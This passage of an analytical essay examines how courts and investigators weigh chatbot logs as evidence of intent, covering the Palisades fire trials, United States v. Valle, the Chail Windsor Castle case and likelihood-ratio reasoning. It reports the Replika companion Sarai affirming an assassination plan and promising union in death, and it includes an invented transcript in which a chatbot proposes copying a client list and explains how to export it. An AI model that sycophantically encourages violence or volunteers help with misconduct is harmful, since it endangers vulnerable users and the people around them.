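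Prosecutors asked jurors to treat some of the chats as candid and this one as staged. Both can be true, since a person can be honest with a chatbot in July and perform for investigators in January. But a lawyer who divides a log this way should have a reason beyond convenience, and in this case the screen recording provides one.

The idea of a diary could also help the defense. Haney said investigators had found no searches about arson or the best way to start a fire, and no purchases of fire-starting materials. If Rinderknecht told ChatGPT about nearly everything in his life, his not mentioning a plan to start a fire is weak evidence that he had none. A man who feared surveillance might have kept a plan to himself, and if he lit the fire on impulse, he would have had no plan to mention.

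Shortly after investigators served a search warrant, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to delete all his video messages from iCloud, according to testimony reported in *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (Hayes, 2026). He was apparently thinking about what investigators might find. He might have wanted to destroy evidence of guilt, but an innocent man might also want to delete embarrassing videos, such as the one Rinderknecht filmed on January 6, in which he said he was having a mental breakdown.

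Staged chats may become more common as people learn that police and courts read chat logs. Possible signs of staging include an extra copy of the chat and a message that gives the chatbot information it doesn't need to answer, such as a sudden declaration of good intentions. Neither sign proves that a message is false, because honest people who expect to be accused also try to leave a good record.

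### The first jury

The first trial included eight days of testimony. Prosecutors used the chats alongside statements from Uber passengers, who described Rinderknecht as "enraged" and reckless that night. Kevin Kelm, an expert on arsonists, testified for the prosecution that Rinderknecht's behavior was consistent with a "societal revenge motivated" arsonist. Such testimony helps show guilt only if innocent people seldom behave the same way. Ed Nordskog, a former Los Angeles fire investigator, testified for the defense that the investigators were "choosing to look at information in a very sinister way."

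Haney asked Montevidoni, who had read the chats, whether he believed that Rinderknecht had wanted to burn down the houses of the rich. Montevidoni was sure that Rinderknecht had set the fire, but he would not tell the jury why. "I can't speak to the intentions of the defendant when he set the fire," he answered.

On June 26, 2026, after two days of deliberation, the jury said it could not agree on any of the three charges, and Hwang declared a mistrial. The AP reported that ten jurors "insisted" Rinderknecht was innocent, though a not-guilty vote means only that a juror had a reasonable doubt.

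Juror No. 4, one of the ten, told reporters afterwards that Rinderknecht's use of ChatGPT was "just being human" and that she talks to it frequently too. "It made me angry that they were putting his character down," she said. She told CBS LA that she didn't think the logs proved anything (Thubron, 2026, *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs to try to link him*).

Her reaction suggests that chatbot evidence can backfire with jurors who use chatbots themselves. Someone who never uses one may find it strange that a grown man asks a program why he is angry, but a regular user may have typed something similar and feel that the prosecutor is criticizing her too. Evidence law tries to stop jurors from convicting a person for his character, but here the attack on Rinderknecht's character seems to have won him some sympathy.

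She was right that confiding in ChatGPT is ordinary, but that answers the question about anger better than the one about the cigarette. Many people vent to a chatbot, while very few stand near a new brush fire and record themselves asking who would be at fault.

Juror No. 4 also had doubts unrelated to the chats. She wasn't convinced that Rinderknecht had been alone in the area, and she thought it unfair to hold him responsible for the whole disaster when firefighters might have prevented it. The other nine jurors who voted to acquit may have had different reasons.

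Laurie Levenson, a professor at Loyola Law School, told Daily Journal in *Hung jury exposes challenges in Palisades fire prosecution* (2026) that she thought prosecutors had expected the ChatGPT evidence to be "very persuasive." She said at least some jurors were not persuaded that Rinderknecht's raising "all sorts of issues" online showed he was responsible for the crime. She added that jurors at a retrial would want "really solid evidence, not just inferences."

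That seems a fair reading of Juror No. 4's remarks, but as an outside observer, Laurie Levenson could not know how the rest of the jury had weighed the chats. The defense lawyer Dmitry Gorin told the same newspaper that the hardest part of the case was connecting the January 1 fire to the much larger one six days later. The chats could not help prove that connection, because it depended on whether roots had smoldered for a week, not on what anyone was thinking.

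### The second jury

Prosecutors retried Rinderknecht in the fall. Firehouse's *Jurors Deliberating in Retrial of Palisades Arson Suspect* (2026) reports that he faced fewer charges and a new jury of six men and six women. The jurors heard about two weeks of testimony and began deliberating on November 18. LAist's *After mistrial, jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (2026) reports that they found him guilty two days later.

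Jurors at the retrial cited Rinderknecht's testimony as key evidence, according to *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026). His testimony was an important difference from the first trial, where his lawyer said as the defense began its case that he was not expected to testify, according to KRDO.

A defendant who testifies can explain what he meant by a message, for instance by saying that he was smoking or that he wanted the pictures for a poster. But prosecutors can then cross-examine him and compare his explanation with the other evidence. A chat that proves little on its own can hurt his defense if it contradicts his testimony. The logs may therefore have contributed indirectly to the conviction, even if the jurors mainly remembered Rinderknecht's testimony.

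The jurors, the charges and the defendant's decision about testifying all changed between the trials, so the two results don't show that the first jury rejected the logs and the second accepted them. Even if prosecutors had shown both juries the same chats, nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to them. An experiment could test the logs' effect by giving mock jurors the same case with and without them.

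The mistrial shows that these chats, together with everything else at the first trial, were not enough to convince ten jurors beyond a reasonable doubt. The chats may still have had value, since evidence can make guilt more likely and still fall well short of proof. Outsiders also read too much into the 10-to-2 vote. Less than five months before the conviction, the lawyer Neama Rahmani told the Daily Journal that the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles "needs to walk away from this case."

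The conviction also does not confirm the prosecutors' interpretation of each chat, because the jury could decide whether Rinderknecht committed the crimes charged without agreeing on what he meant by anything he typed. For example, he could have lit the fire because he was lonely on New Year's Eve, with little connection to his July pictures of laughing billionaires.

Rinderknecht made one of the most suggestive remarks in the case outside the logs, in a taped interview with ATF agent Matthew Beals. He said that "they" had set up an unbalanced system, then added, "This is what I disrupted." Beals told the first jury that Rinderknecht was inadvertently referring to the fire, according to KESQ. The remark is ambiguous too, since it doesn't mention the fire and a person can feel that he has disrupted a system in other ways. But Beals could ask him what he meant.

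## Violent fantasy told to a chatbot

People write about killing because they are working on a horror story, are furious with someone, find it sexually exciting, or mean to do it, and the messages can look the same whatever the reason. Jonathan Rinderknecht's pictures of a burning city are one example of this common problem. Courts faced it before chatbots were widely used, in cases about online conversations between strangers. What people did offline has usually been better evidence of intent than how violent their messages were.

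### The police officer on the fetish site

Gilberto Valle was a New York City police officer who spent his nights on Dark Fetish Network, a website for people with violent sexual fantasies. He sent other members photographs of women he knew, including his wife, and discussed kidnapping, killing and eating them. In September 2012 his wife installed monitoring software on their shared laptop and read the messages. She moved out with their baby and contacted federal authorities.

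A jury convicted Valle of conspiring to kidnap. The trial judge, Paul Gardephe, threw out the verdict for lack of evidence, and the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld his decision two to one in *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015). Prosecutors had to prove a genuine agreement between Valle and at least one other person, and a specific intent to carry out a kidnapping.

Prosecutors built their case on the messages. Valle had talked to 24 people on the site. A team of about ten agents and prosecutors read thousands of messages and decided that his chats with 21 of them were fantasy and his chats with three were real. The lead FBI agent testified that the "real" chats contained dates, names and activities that someone would use in a real crime, while people in the other chats had used the word "fantasy."

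The appeals court found no such difference between the "real" and "fantasy" chats. In one exchange that the government counted as fantasy, Valle and another man agreed on a date for a kidnapping, a price of $4,000 and a place to hand the woman over. In many of the "fantasy" chats, nobody said they were fantasizing. One evening in July 2012, Valle discussed kidnapping the same woman in a "real" chat and, an hour later, in a "fantasy" one.

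The plans in *United States v. Valle* made little sense. Valle had agreed to kidnap one woman in Manhattan, kidnap another in Ohio and lure his wife to India or Pakistan, all on February 20, 2012. He described a remote cabin and special equipment that he didn't own and never tried to get. He didn't know his correspondents' real names and never spoke to them by phone. When a kidnapping date came, nobody mentioned it. The trial judge, Gardephe, thought the only plausible explanation for this silence was that everyone involved understood no kidnapping would take place.

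Prosecutors also cited what Valle did outside the chats. He had searched the internet for how to kidnap someone. The appeals court accepted that such searches can be relevant, but said that interest in a crime "does not by itself prove intent." Valle had also been on one woman's street two days after he allegedly agreed to kidnap her, and had given a false reason for being there. The court held that a false excuse was not enough when the other evidence was weak.

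The hardest episode for the defense was Valle's drive to Maryland in July 2012 to have lunch with a college friend. That same month, he was discussing kidnapping her with Dale Bolinger, a man in England. But Valle brought his wife and baby to the lunch, and the couple had tried to see this friend on earlier visits. Bolinger asked twice for her address, and Valle pretended not to know it. He also sent Bolinger a "blueprint" for the kidnapping that gave her a false last name and date of birth. The majority saw this as an effort to hide anything that could help someone find her.

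The judges applied a rule about proof, without finding that Valle was harmless. Under that rule, if the evidence supports guilt and innocence about equally, even when read in the prosecution's favor, a reasonable jury must have a reasonable doubt.

In May 2012 Valle took a real step when he used a police database to look up a woman whose kidnapping he had discussed on the site. He was separately convicted of misusing a computer, but the court reversed that conviction because it read the statute as not covering someone who was allowed to use the database. The majority didn't weigh the search as evidence of his intent to kidnap, perhaps because the woman was not one of the five named as targets in the conspiracy charge.

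### What the dissenting judge saw

Judge Chester Straub thought his colleagues had usurped the jury's role. An appeals court is supposed to ask whether any reasonable jury could have convicted. A genuine agreement about one victim would have been enough, and Straub found that agreement in the Maryland plan. Bolinger had asked whether Valle would really go through with it, and Valle had said yes. After his arrest, Valle told an agent that Bolinger was "more serious" than the others.

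Straub also had an answer to each sign of fantasy. Valle might have withheld the address because he didn't trust Bolinger to wait for him. He might have invented the cabin to keep Bolinger interested. The two men might have let the date pass because they had turned to other targets, and dropping a conspiracy doesn't undo the crime of agreeing to it.

The dissenting judge's best point was that the majority's reasoning about the internet searches was circular. The majority discounted them because Valle had made them "in a context of deep fantasy," but the searches were part of the evidence about whether the context was fantasy. The same circularity is a danger with any violent log. Readers who have already decided whether the user was pretending or serious can interpret the evidence to fit, explaining away almost anything as fantasy or treating a family lunch as surveillance.

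The majority still seems right about the facts. Role-play explains the hidden address, the imaginary cabin and the forgotten date, while Straub needed a separate explanation for each. His argument about the jury is harder to dismiss, because the 12 jurors who heard the witnesses had unanimously rejected the role-play explanation. But Gardephe worried that "disgust and revulsion" had produced their verdict, and that prosecutors had encouraged this by stressing that Valle was a police officer. Violent chat logs are likely to affect other juries in the same way.

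### Replacing the stranger with a chatbot

Valle's correspondents were people, and any of them might have been serious. Under the rule the appeals court applied, a conspiracy needs at least two people who really agree, so someone who plots only with a chatbot presumably isn't guilty of conspiracy. The conversation is then usually evidence of some other offense, such as stalking, attempted murder or murder. Those offenses normally involve conduct that can be compared with the log, which helps in interpreting it.

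The signs that persuaded the court in *Valle* also need adjusting for chatbots. A human accomplice who thinks a kidnapping is planned for Friday will want to know on Saturday what went wrong. Few chatbots will bring it up, so only the user's silence is informative. A user who sets a date, lets it pass and starts a new scenario about someone else the next evening is behaving much as Valle did.

False claims may be stronger evidence of role-play in a chatbot log than in a conversation between people. Straub could suggest that Valle lied about his cabin to keep a partner interested, but a user has less reason to impress a program. A user who lives in a studio apartment but tells a chatbot that he owns a soundproof basement is probably making up a story.

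The word "fantasy" deserves less weight than the FBI agent gave it. Chatbots refuse many requests for help with violence, so a user who wants real help has a reason to say he is writing a novel, and an actual novelist would say the same. The word's absence is also weak evidence of real intent, since people who enjoy role-play often try not to break the illusion.

### The man who told Sarai he was an assassin

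On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer saw 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail walking through the private grounds of Windsor Castle in a metal mask, carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika, an app for making AI friends and partners.

Chail pleaded guilty to three offenses, including one under the Treason Act of 1842, and his lawyers accepted that he had intended to kill. The judge still had to decide how responsible he was, which depended partly on when the intention formed and when he became mentally ill. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, drew on six days of psychiatric evidence and set out the following events:

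| Date in 2021 | What Chail did or wrote | What Sarai replied |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Formed the plan, according to what he later told a psychiatrist | He hadn't yet created Sarai |
| September | Searched for "Sandringham Christmas," after the royal estate | He hadn't yet created Sarai |
| November 9 | Bought the crossbow | He hadn't yet created Sarai |
| December 2 | Joined Replika | |
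| December 5 | Said he was an assassin, and asked if Sarai still loved him | Not given in the remarks |
| December 11 | Said he would probably die achieving his purpose | It wanted to prevent that, and his purpose was to live |
| December 13 | Asked if he was mad, delusional or insecure | It didn't think so |
| December 17 | Said he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen | Not given in the remarks |
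| December 22 | Asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned | That would be all right |
| December 24 | Said that he would die the next day | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death |

The idea of killing the Queen did not come from Sarai. Chail bought the crossbow 23 days before he joined Replika, and had already tried to get a gun. According to Gizmodo, prosecutors argued that Chail decided to act only after telling Sarai what he was thinking. That is hard to reconcile with the purchase, unless they meant his final decision to go ahead.

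The plan's start date of early 2021 is less certain. In a journal he kept in a draft email, Chail wrote that he had been planning the attack since he was at school. But he also wrote, "I will remove the parts of me lying," and one psychiatrist thought he had changed entries to make it look as if he had always intended revenge. Chail later told a doctor that he had exaggerated how long he had been planning.

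Early in 2021 he had applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police and several military units. He told the prosecution's psychiatrist, Professor Blackwood, that he had made some of these applications to get close to the royal family, and Hilliard was sure this was true. He had also told his own doctor that the police job would have been "cool." The applications alone are consistent with either a plot or an ordinary search for work. The crossbow is much better evidence because it has a definite date and doesn't depend on his memory.

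### What the chatbot contributed

When Chail said that he was an assassin, Sarai answered that it was impressed, and when he asked if he could succeed even with the Queen at Windsor, it said yes. Hilliard's remarks don't quote these two replies, though the press reported them widely, but they do record the psychiatrists' views of the chats. Blackwood thought that Sarai's supportive programming "may have served to bolster and reinforce" Chail's intentions. Dr. Brown, who was treating Chail, thought that his loneliness, depression and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to Sarai's encouragement.

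Both doctors gave cautious opinions. Chail already had the weapon and a target. The Replika chats plausibly made him more confident, but there is no way to tell whether he would have stayed home without them.

Sarai may have affected Chail's motive more than his intent. Chail expected guards to kill him, and he told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor." The remarks first record this idea on December 11, when Chail spoke about meeting Sarai after death. By December 24, Sarai had agreed that they would be united. A man who expects to die in an attack is more likely to go through with it if he looks forward to the afterlife, so Sarai's agreement could have mattered even though it did not concern the Queen.

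Sarai's messages also seem to have helped stop him. Two months later, Chail told police that while hiding in the castle grounds he had remembered Sarai's message that his purpose was to live. "I'm not a killer," he said. This explanation makes him look better, and he gave it while a patient in a secure hospital. But he dropped the crossbow when the officer told him to, and Hilliard accepted that he had abandoned the plan because he remembered Sarai's words.

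A prosecutor could accurately quote the chatbot Sarai's December 22 reply to show it encouraging an assassin, and Replika's lawyers could just as accurately quote its December 11 reply to show it talking him out of dying. The replies probably depended heavily on how Chail framed each message. Sarai objected when he talked about dying and reassured him when he asked for reassurance.

The experts also disagreed about what Chail believed Sarai was. On December 18 he wrote, "You love me because it's your programming." Blackwood took this as a sign that Chail knew he was talking to a machine, and found very little in the chats to suggest psychosis. Dr. Hafferty, another of the doctors who had treated Chail, thought he had tested whether Sarai was real and then ignored the answer. Hilliard agreed with Hafferty that by Christmas Day the belief was delusional. Hilliard relied on much more than the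 chats, including the journal, a video and Chail's behavior in the hospital, where he refused to let staff remove his clothes.

Hilliard found that Chail became psychotic no earlier than the autumn, and that his idea of killing the Queen "pre-dated that." The illness built on an existing preoccupation. Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years, beginning in a high-security hospital. He reduced the sentence for mental disorder, but not separately for the chatbot's encouragement.

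The appeals court in *Valle* treated bizarre elements in Valle's chats as signs of fantasy, but Chail's case shows the limits of that reasoning, because his plan was at least as strange. He called himself Darth Chailus and identified as a Sith Lord, a type of villain in *Star Wars*. Someone reading only his messages to Sarai might have taken them for role-play, especially since the app offered it and Sarai had suggested it on December 9. The cases differ in that Chail's crossbow was real, unlike Valle's cabin.

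### Darren Zhou's anonymous texts

Neither Chail nor Valle is known to have threatened his intended victim directly, but Darren Zhou, a Florida man, was sending anonymous texts to his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI about a ChatGPT user's messages, and in May 2026 the FBI alerted police in Palm Beach County. According to a police affidavit described by Waldvogel and De Vynck, the user had been telling ChatGPT since March that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. He described where he would wait for her after volleyball practice and said he also planned to harm himself.

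On their own, these messages did not settle the question raised in *Valle*, which was whether the writer intended violence or was only fantasizing. Zhou was writing about a real woman and knew something about her routine, but Valle had also written about real women and claimed to have watched them. Zhou seems to have focused on one woman, while Valle discussed up to 100. Even so, a rejected boyfriend might describe a murder to a chatbot out of rage, without intending to commit one.

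Local police identified the woman from information the FBI had forwarded, and learned that Zhou had been texting her anonymously since the breakup. One text read, "Cant wait to smell you." The message is frightening but vague, and a defense lawyer might have called it a crude attempt to win her back. The chats made that explanation much harder to believe. The texts, in turn, showed that Zhou's obsession extended beyond ChatGPT to secretly contacting the woman he wrote about, whereas Valle had hidden his friend's address from the man who asked for it.

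Police arrested him in May and charged him with stalking and making electronic threats. They based the charges on both sets of messages and said in court documents that the chats made the threats more credible. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation.

The plea doesn't establish that Zhou would have killed her. Stalking and threatening someone are crimes even if the threat is a bluff, and prosecutors didn't have to prove at trial what he intended to do next. The plea also doesn't settle whether a message that only a chatbot receives can count as a threat. Police had the texts as well, so his case would have been a poor test of this.

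The reporting doesn't include ChatGPT's replies. If ChatGPT urged Zhou to get help and he kept returning to the plan, his persistence would be more worrying. If it helped him develop the scene, some of the detail might have come from ChatGPT. Either way, the texts were entirely his own, and a chatbot's sycophancy explains them less than it explains the rest of the evidence.

### Gothic stories in Massachusetts

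Fiction is harder to interpret than a stated plan because the user never says he wants anything to happen. A pending murder case in Massachusetts may depend partly on how such fiction is interpreted. On August 11, 2026, police found a 45-year-old woman and her 14-year-old son dead in their home in Acton. The next day they arrested her other son, Arjun Aravind, 17, who is charged with both murders.

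District attorney Marian Ryan told reporters that the accused teenager had recently used the internet and ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about the killing of his family, according to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT to create* (2026). She compared the stories to Gothic novels and said he had created characters and asked what would happen to them. She said the stories "seem to appear to relate to threats to his family not surviving."

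These are allegations, and the teenager has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer, Debra DeWitt, told a local television station that he did not realize his mother and brother were dead until after his arrest. She also asked for a mental evaluation. When the judge asked whether it would assess his fitness for trial or his responsibility for the crime, she answered, "That's to be determined," according to Court TV. INDIA New England News' *Indian-American Acton Teen Arjun Aravind Indicted in Deaths of Mother and Brother* (2026) reported his indictment on October 8.

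Little else about the chats is public because a judge agreed to impound further details of the case, Boston 25 News reported. Ryan's description could fit very different logs. They might show a boy who likes horror asking for a story about a cursed house, and ChatGPT proposing that the mother die in the second chapter. Or they might show him giving the characters his relatives' names, describing his own home and repeatedly asking whether the son would get caught. The second log would be far more damaging, although even that could be a teenager expressing anger at his parents.

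Press coverage has already made the stories sound more definite. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Massachusetts Teen Arjun Aravind Used ChatGPT to Script Chilling Gothic Murder Stories* (2026) uses the word "script," which suggests that he wrote out the killings in advance, though Ryan didn't say that. According to the same article, authorities have not concluded that AI caused the crime.

Hindsight makes this kind of evidence look stronger than it is. Investigators read the boy's stories because two people in his family were dead. If nothing had happened, a teacher might have found the same stories merely gloomy. It would help to compare them with everything else he wrote. One violent story among 200 about dragons and football would mean less than a sudden change of subject in the weeks before the deaths. Evidence from outside the log may matter more. The boy's father told police that his son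 had had behavior problems over the past year and that the family had hidden knives from him, according to the same CP24 report. This suggests that people who knew him already feared what he might do, whether or not they had seen the stories.

Prosecutors might use the stories to argue that he had thought about the killings beforehand. If the evaluation finds that he was seriously ill, his lawyer might use them to argue that he could no longer separate the stories from his life. Writers can come to believe their own fiction, as the screenwriter in Moore and colleagues' study did. But the charge concerns his state of mind when his mother and brother died, and how much each story can show about that depends partly on its date.

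### Why most violent fantasies predict little

A violent message is stronger evidence of danger if few harmless people write such messages. In an earlier opinion quoted by the *Valle* majority, Judge Andrew Kleinfeld suggested that most people who have fantasies about sexual crimes "probably refrain from acting on them," out of conscience or fear of punishment. He was relying on common sense, and the passage gives no figures. The FBI put 21 of Valle's 24 correspondents in the fantasy group, which supports his view, but people on a fetish site are hardly typical of the public.

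When few of the users who describe violence to a chatbot intend it, most of the users a company flags can be false alarms, even if its reviewers have a low error rate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million users describe hurting someone they know and 100 of them mean to do it. The reviewers correctly flag 90 of those 100, but they also wrongly flag 1 percent of the others, which is 9,999 people. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged users would mean to do it.

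The reviewers could require stronger evidence before flagging anyone. If they flagged only one harmless user in 10,000, that would be about 100 people. But a stricter test would probably miss more of the dangerous users. If it caught 50 of the 100, a third of the flagged users would be dangerous, and 50 dangerous users would go unnoticed.

The true numbers could be very different, and they probably vary with what people write. Far more users presumably ask for a murder mystery than name a former girlfriend and where she parks. Outside evidence also changes the calculation. Very few people who vent about an ex are also texting her anonymously, so evidence of those texts excludes most of the harmless users from the comparison.

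### "Imminent and credible"

OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of dangerous behavior and pass those it flags to human reviewers. In an April 2026 blog post, quoted by Waldvogel and De Vynck, the company said it reports a user to law enforcement if a reviewer finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

"Imminent" refers to time, and a user who writes about tomorrow comes closer to it than one who writes about someday. "Credible" refers to whether the user means it and could do it. A reviewer can look for a real person's name, a place, a claim to own a weapon, or a plan that stays the same from day to day. But Valle's chats also had names, places and dates, and in the view of two courts, agents and prosecutors with far more time could not reliably separate his real chats from his fantasies.

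The reviewer's main difficulty is that credibility depends largely on facts outside the conversation. Someone reading Chail's messages on December 17 could not have known that a crossbow had arrived five weeks before. The reviewer of Zhou's chats presumably couldn't see the texts to his ex-girlfriend. Police can check such facts, which is a good reason to report a user who names a real target even if the reviewer is unsure of his intent. A report doesn't need to meet the standard of proof for a conviction. Valle's wife was right to call the authorities about the messages she found, even though the prosecution in *Valle* failed to meet that standard.

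A strict requirement that the threat be "imminent" is harder to defend. Chail's plan had existed for months before it became urgent, and he didn't ask Sarai about moving the attack forward until three days before it. If a report has to wait until there is a date, police may have almost no time to act. Zhou had been writing about his ex-girlfriend for around two months when the FBI contacted local police, so OpenAI apparently doesn't take "imminent" to mean within the next few hours.

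OpenAI has also reported a man in Brazil who told ChatGPT that he wanted to hire a hit man to kill him and his eight-year-old son. The FBI passed the report to the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him. The company wouldn't tell the Post how many users it has reported. Without that number and some account of what police found in each case, outsiders can't tell how often its reviewers are right.

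Reporting too many users also does harm. Police may question or search someone who was writing a thriller, and people who have frightening thoughts may stop describing them to anyone. Valle spent 20 months in jail before his sentencing. Moore and colleagues found that software that flags violent messages raises many false alarms.

Missing a real threat can be far worse than mistaking a fantasy for one. Before the February 2026 mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had banned the accused person's account for policy violations but declined to report the conversations to Canadian authorities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting police, and families of the victims have sued. OpenAI has since said it will be more proactive about telling authorities of worrying conversations.

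A warning might not have prevented the killings. Police would have needed lawful grounds to act, and a conversation that looks like an obvious threat afterwards may have looked like many others at the time. But a ban was a poor substitute for a report. It ended the user's access to ChatGPT and took away OpenAI's best view of what the user was thinking, without alerting anyone who could have checked for other signs of danger.

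Lawyers will probably try to use these decisions about whether to report a user as evidence of intent. A prosecutor may tell jurors that the company's own reviewers found the defendant's messages credible enough to report. A defendant whose chats OpenAI reviewed but didn't report may argue that trained staff saw no real threat. Neither argument deserves much weight, because the reviewers had little besides the messages to go on. Tumbler Ridge is also a reason not to be reassured by a decision not to report.

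## How to weigh a line in a chat log

A line in a chat log is evidence of intent only if people who have the intent are more likely to write it than people who don't. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. It is part of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use here with odds:

odds of intent after reading the line = odds before reading it × P(line | intent) / P(line | no intent)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the line doesn't change the odds of intent, and if it is 10, the odds become ten times as high. Odds of 1 to 4 equal a probability of 20 percent.

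### The same plan, raised by the user or by the chatbot

Suppose an insurance agent leaves her agency for a competitor, and the agency sues her for planning to take its client list. Apart from her AI chats, the evidence suggests a 20 percent chance that she intended to take it. The numbers in this example are invented.

In one version of the log, she opens a chat by typing, "How do I copy our client list before I quit?" Perhaps 20 of every 100 departing agents who intend to take a list would type something like this, compared with 1 of every 100 who don't. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds that she intends to take the list rise from 1:4 to 5:1, a probability of 83 percent.

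In another version, she asks how to leave on good terms. The chatbot suggests saving a copy of her client list, and she answers, "yes, go on." Perhaps 80 of every 100 agents with the intent would answer that way, but so would 40 of every 100 without it, because they are curious or want to read the rest of the advice. The likelihood ratio is only 2, which raises the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent.

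The ratio fell from 20 to 2 because the chatbot's suggestion made an incriminating line four times as common among agents with the intent but 40 times as common among those without it. A detail in a confession is weaker evidence for the same reason if a detective mentioned it first. The figures need not be exact, since "yes, go on" would remain the weaker evidence unless fewer than 4 in 100 agents without the intent would write it.

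The suggestion might also be evidence, if something she wrote prompted it. To allow for this, the likelihood ratio needs two parts:

P(suggestion | intent) / P(suggestion | no intent) × P(reply | suggestion, intent) / P(reply | suggestion, no intent)

If the chatbot gives this advice to anyone who mentions quitting, the first part is 1 and can be ignored. If it gives the advice mainly to people who complain that the clients are really theirs, the first part is higher. But then the advice is evidence only because it reflects her complaint, so a reader who has already counted the complaint shouldn't count the advice too.

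Nobody has measured these rates for real users, so a lawyer who gave a jury such figures would be making them up. The formula is still useful because it makes readers ask how often an innocent person would have written the same thing.

### Why fifty agreeing turns don't count fifty times

The likelihood ratios of successive replies can be multiplied only if each ratio takes the earlier replies into account. Suppose the agent goes along with the chatbot for fifty turns, and each reply, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 2. It would be a mistake to multiply these ratios to get 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, which would make her intent practically certain.

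A user who plays along on one turn will probably play along on the next. If, after the first "yes", 97 percent of users with the intent would keep agreeing and 95 percent of those without it would too, each further reply has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. All fifty replies together then have a ratio of between 5 and 6.

Real chats show this kind of dependence. In the delusional conversations that Mehta and colleagues analyzed, a user's delusional message made further ones from that user more likely, and this effect halved after about 2.4 of the user's turns. The researchers had 390,447 messages but only 19 people, so for part of their analysis they estimated their margin of error by resampling whole people instead of single messages. Treating each message as separate evidence would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

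A later turn adds more evidence when something has changed since the earlier one. For example, the agent might keep discussing copying the list after the chatbot warns her that it could break her contract, or she might return to the idea unprompted a week later. Someone who was only playing along would have had a good reason or opportunity to stop.

### Searching a log after the event

Suppose that one innocent conversation in 1,000 contains a line that would look incriminating after a particular crime. An innocent person with 50 conversations has about a 5 percent chance of having at least one such line, and one with 2,000 has an 86 percent chance. Even if every guilty person with 2,000 conversations had such a line, finding one would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

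Investigators also know what to look for only because they know what happened. The criminal complaint against Jonathan Rinderknecht quotes a picture prompt that described a burning forest, but also poor people trying to get past a gigantic gate with a dollar sign on it. The fire attracted attention because he was accused of arson, but prosecutors would probably have emphasized the gate if he had been accused of breaking into a gated estate.

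These calculations apply to vague lines that could look sinister in light of many different crimes. A message that names the victim and the date is so rare among innocent people that it remains strong evidence even in a very large log.

An investigator can reduce the problem by writing down the search terms and relevant dates before opening the log. The report should then give the number of conversations searched and the lines that matched, including any that point the other way. Having someone who doesn't know the accusation read a sample of the chats would also help, though such a person may be hard to find in a famous case.

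### Six questions for each passage

Before estimating how telling a passage is, a reader can ask:

- Who introduced the idea? The answer may be in an earlier chat, an uploaded file or the chatbot's stored memory.
- What did the user add? A name, a date or a correction that the chatbot couldn't have known counts for more than "great idea."
- Did the user resist or steer? Rejecting a suggestion is evidence against intent, and continuing after a refusal is usually evidence for it.
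- Was it fiction or inquiry? The word "story" proves little by itself, so the reader should check whether the user brought in real people and real arrangements.
- What happened outside the chat? The user may have bought something or contacted someone, or carried out the plan, as Krafton did. Doing nothing is informative too.
- What is missing? The log may lack rejected replies, deleted chats or the system prompt.

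At least two people should answer these questions separately. Moore and colleagues wrote definitions for the labels they applied to messages, with examples that did and didn't fit, and revised them over three rounds. Their human readers still scored only 0.61 for agreement, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If two careful readers answer differently about a passage, jurors should probably treat it as ambiguous.

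### An invented transcript

The table applies the questions to a longer version of the agent's chat, which took place on the evening of June 3.

| Turn | What it contains | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, agent | She is thinking of leaving and asks how to do it on good terms | She chose the subject, but it has nothing to do with the list |
| 2, chatbot | Five pieces of advice, including saving a copy of her client list | The idea seems to come from the chatbot |
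| 3, agent | "yes, go on" | Weak evidence of interest, and it could refer to any of the five |
| 4, chatbot | Instructions for exporting the list, with a proposal to do it on Friday evening | The method and timing are the chatbot's |
| 5, agent | Her clients are mostly small restaurants, and she asks if they would follow her | She adds a fact and reveals a possible motive, but doesn't take up the export |
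| 6, chatbot | Many would, but the list may belong to the agency | If she read this, she knew about the problem |
| 7, agent | "Does the system record exports?" | The best line for the agency, because she raises detection herself, right after the warning |
| 8, chatbot | It probably does, and she could ask for permission | The chatbot offers a lawful option |
| 9, agent | "ok, help me write the resignation letter" | She may have dropped the idea, or she may have learned what she needed |

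The agency's lawyer would probably quote turns 3, 4 and 7 together, which makes them look like a plan with a method, a date and a concern about getting caught. But the method and the date came from the chatbot, so the agency's case depends mostly on turn 7.

She may have an innocent reason for asking about exports. For example, she may export lists for routine work and worry that it will look bad once she resigns. Suppose that, after the first six turns, 15 of every 100 agents with the intent would ask this question, compared with 3 of every 100 without it. That is a ratio of 5, and multiplying it by the ratio of 2 for "yes, go on" gives 10. If we treat turns 5 and 9 as neutral, the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:2, a probability of 71 percent. That might be enough in a civil suit, but it would be far too low for a criminal conviction.

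Evidence from outside the chat could easily change this. If the agency's software shows that she exported the whole list that Friday evening, the chat adds little to the proof that she took it, though turn 6 helps show she knew she might have no right to take it. If she exported nothing before she left, turn 9 looks much more like a change of mind.

Material missing from the log matters too. An earlier chat might show her asking how to "keep my clients." If the chatbot used that chat when it wrote turn 2, the idea would be partly hers.

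### Replaying the conversation

An expert can adapt the method of SWAY, a counterfactual measure of sycophancy, to test whether the chatbot would have suggested saving the list even if the user had written turn 1 differently. The expert runs turn 1 through the same model many times, in the original wording and in altered versions, and counts how often the suggestion appears.

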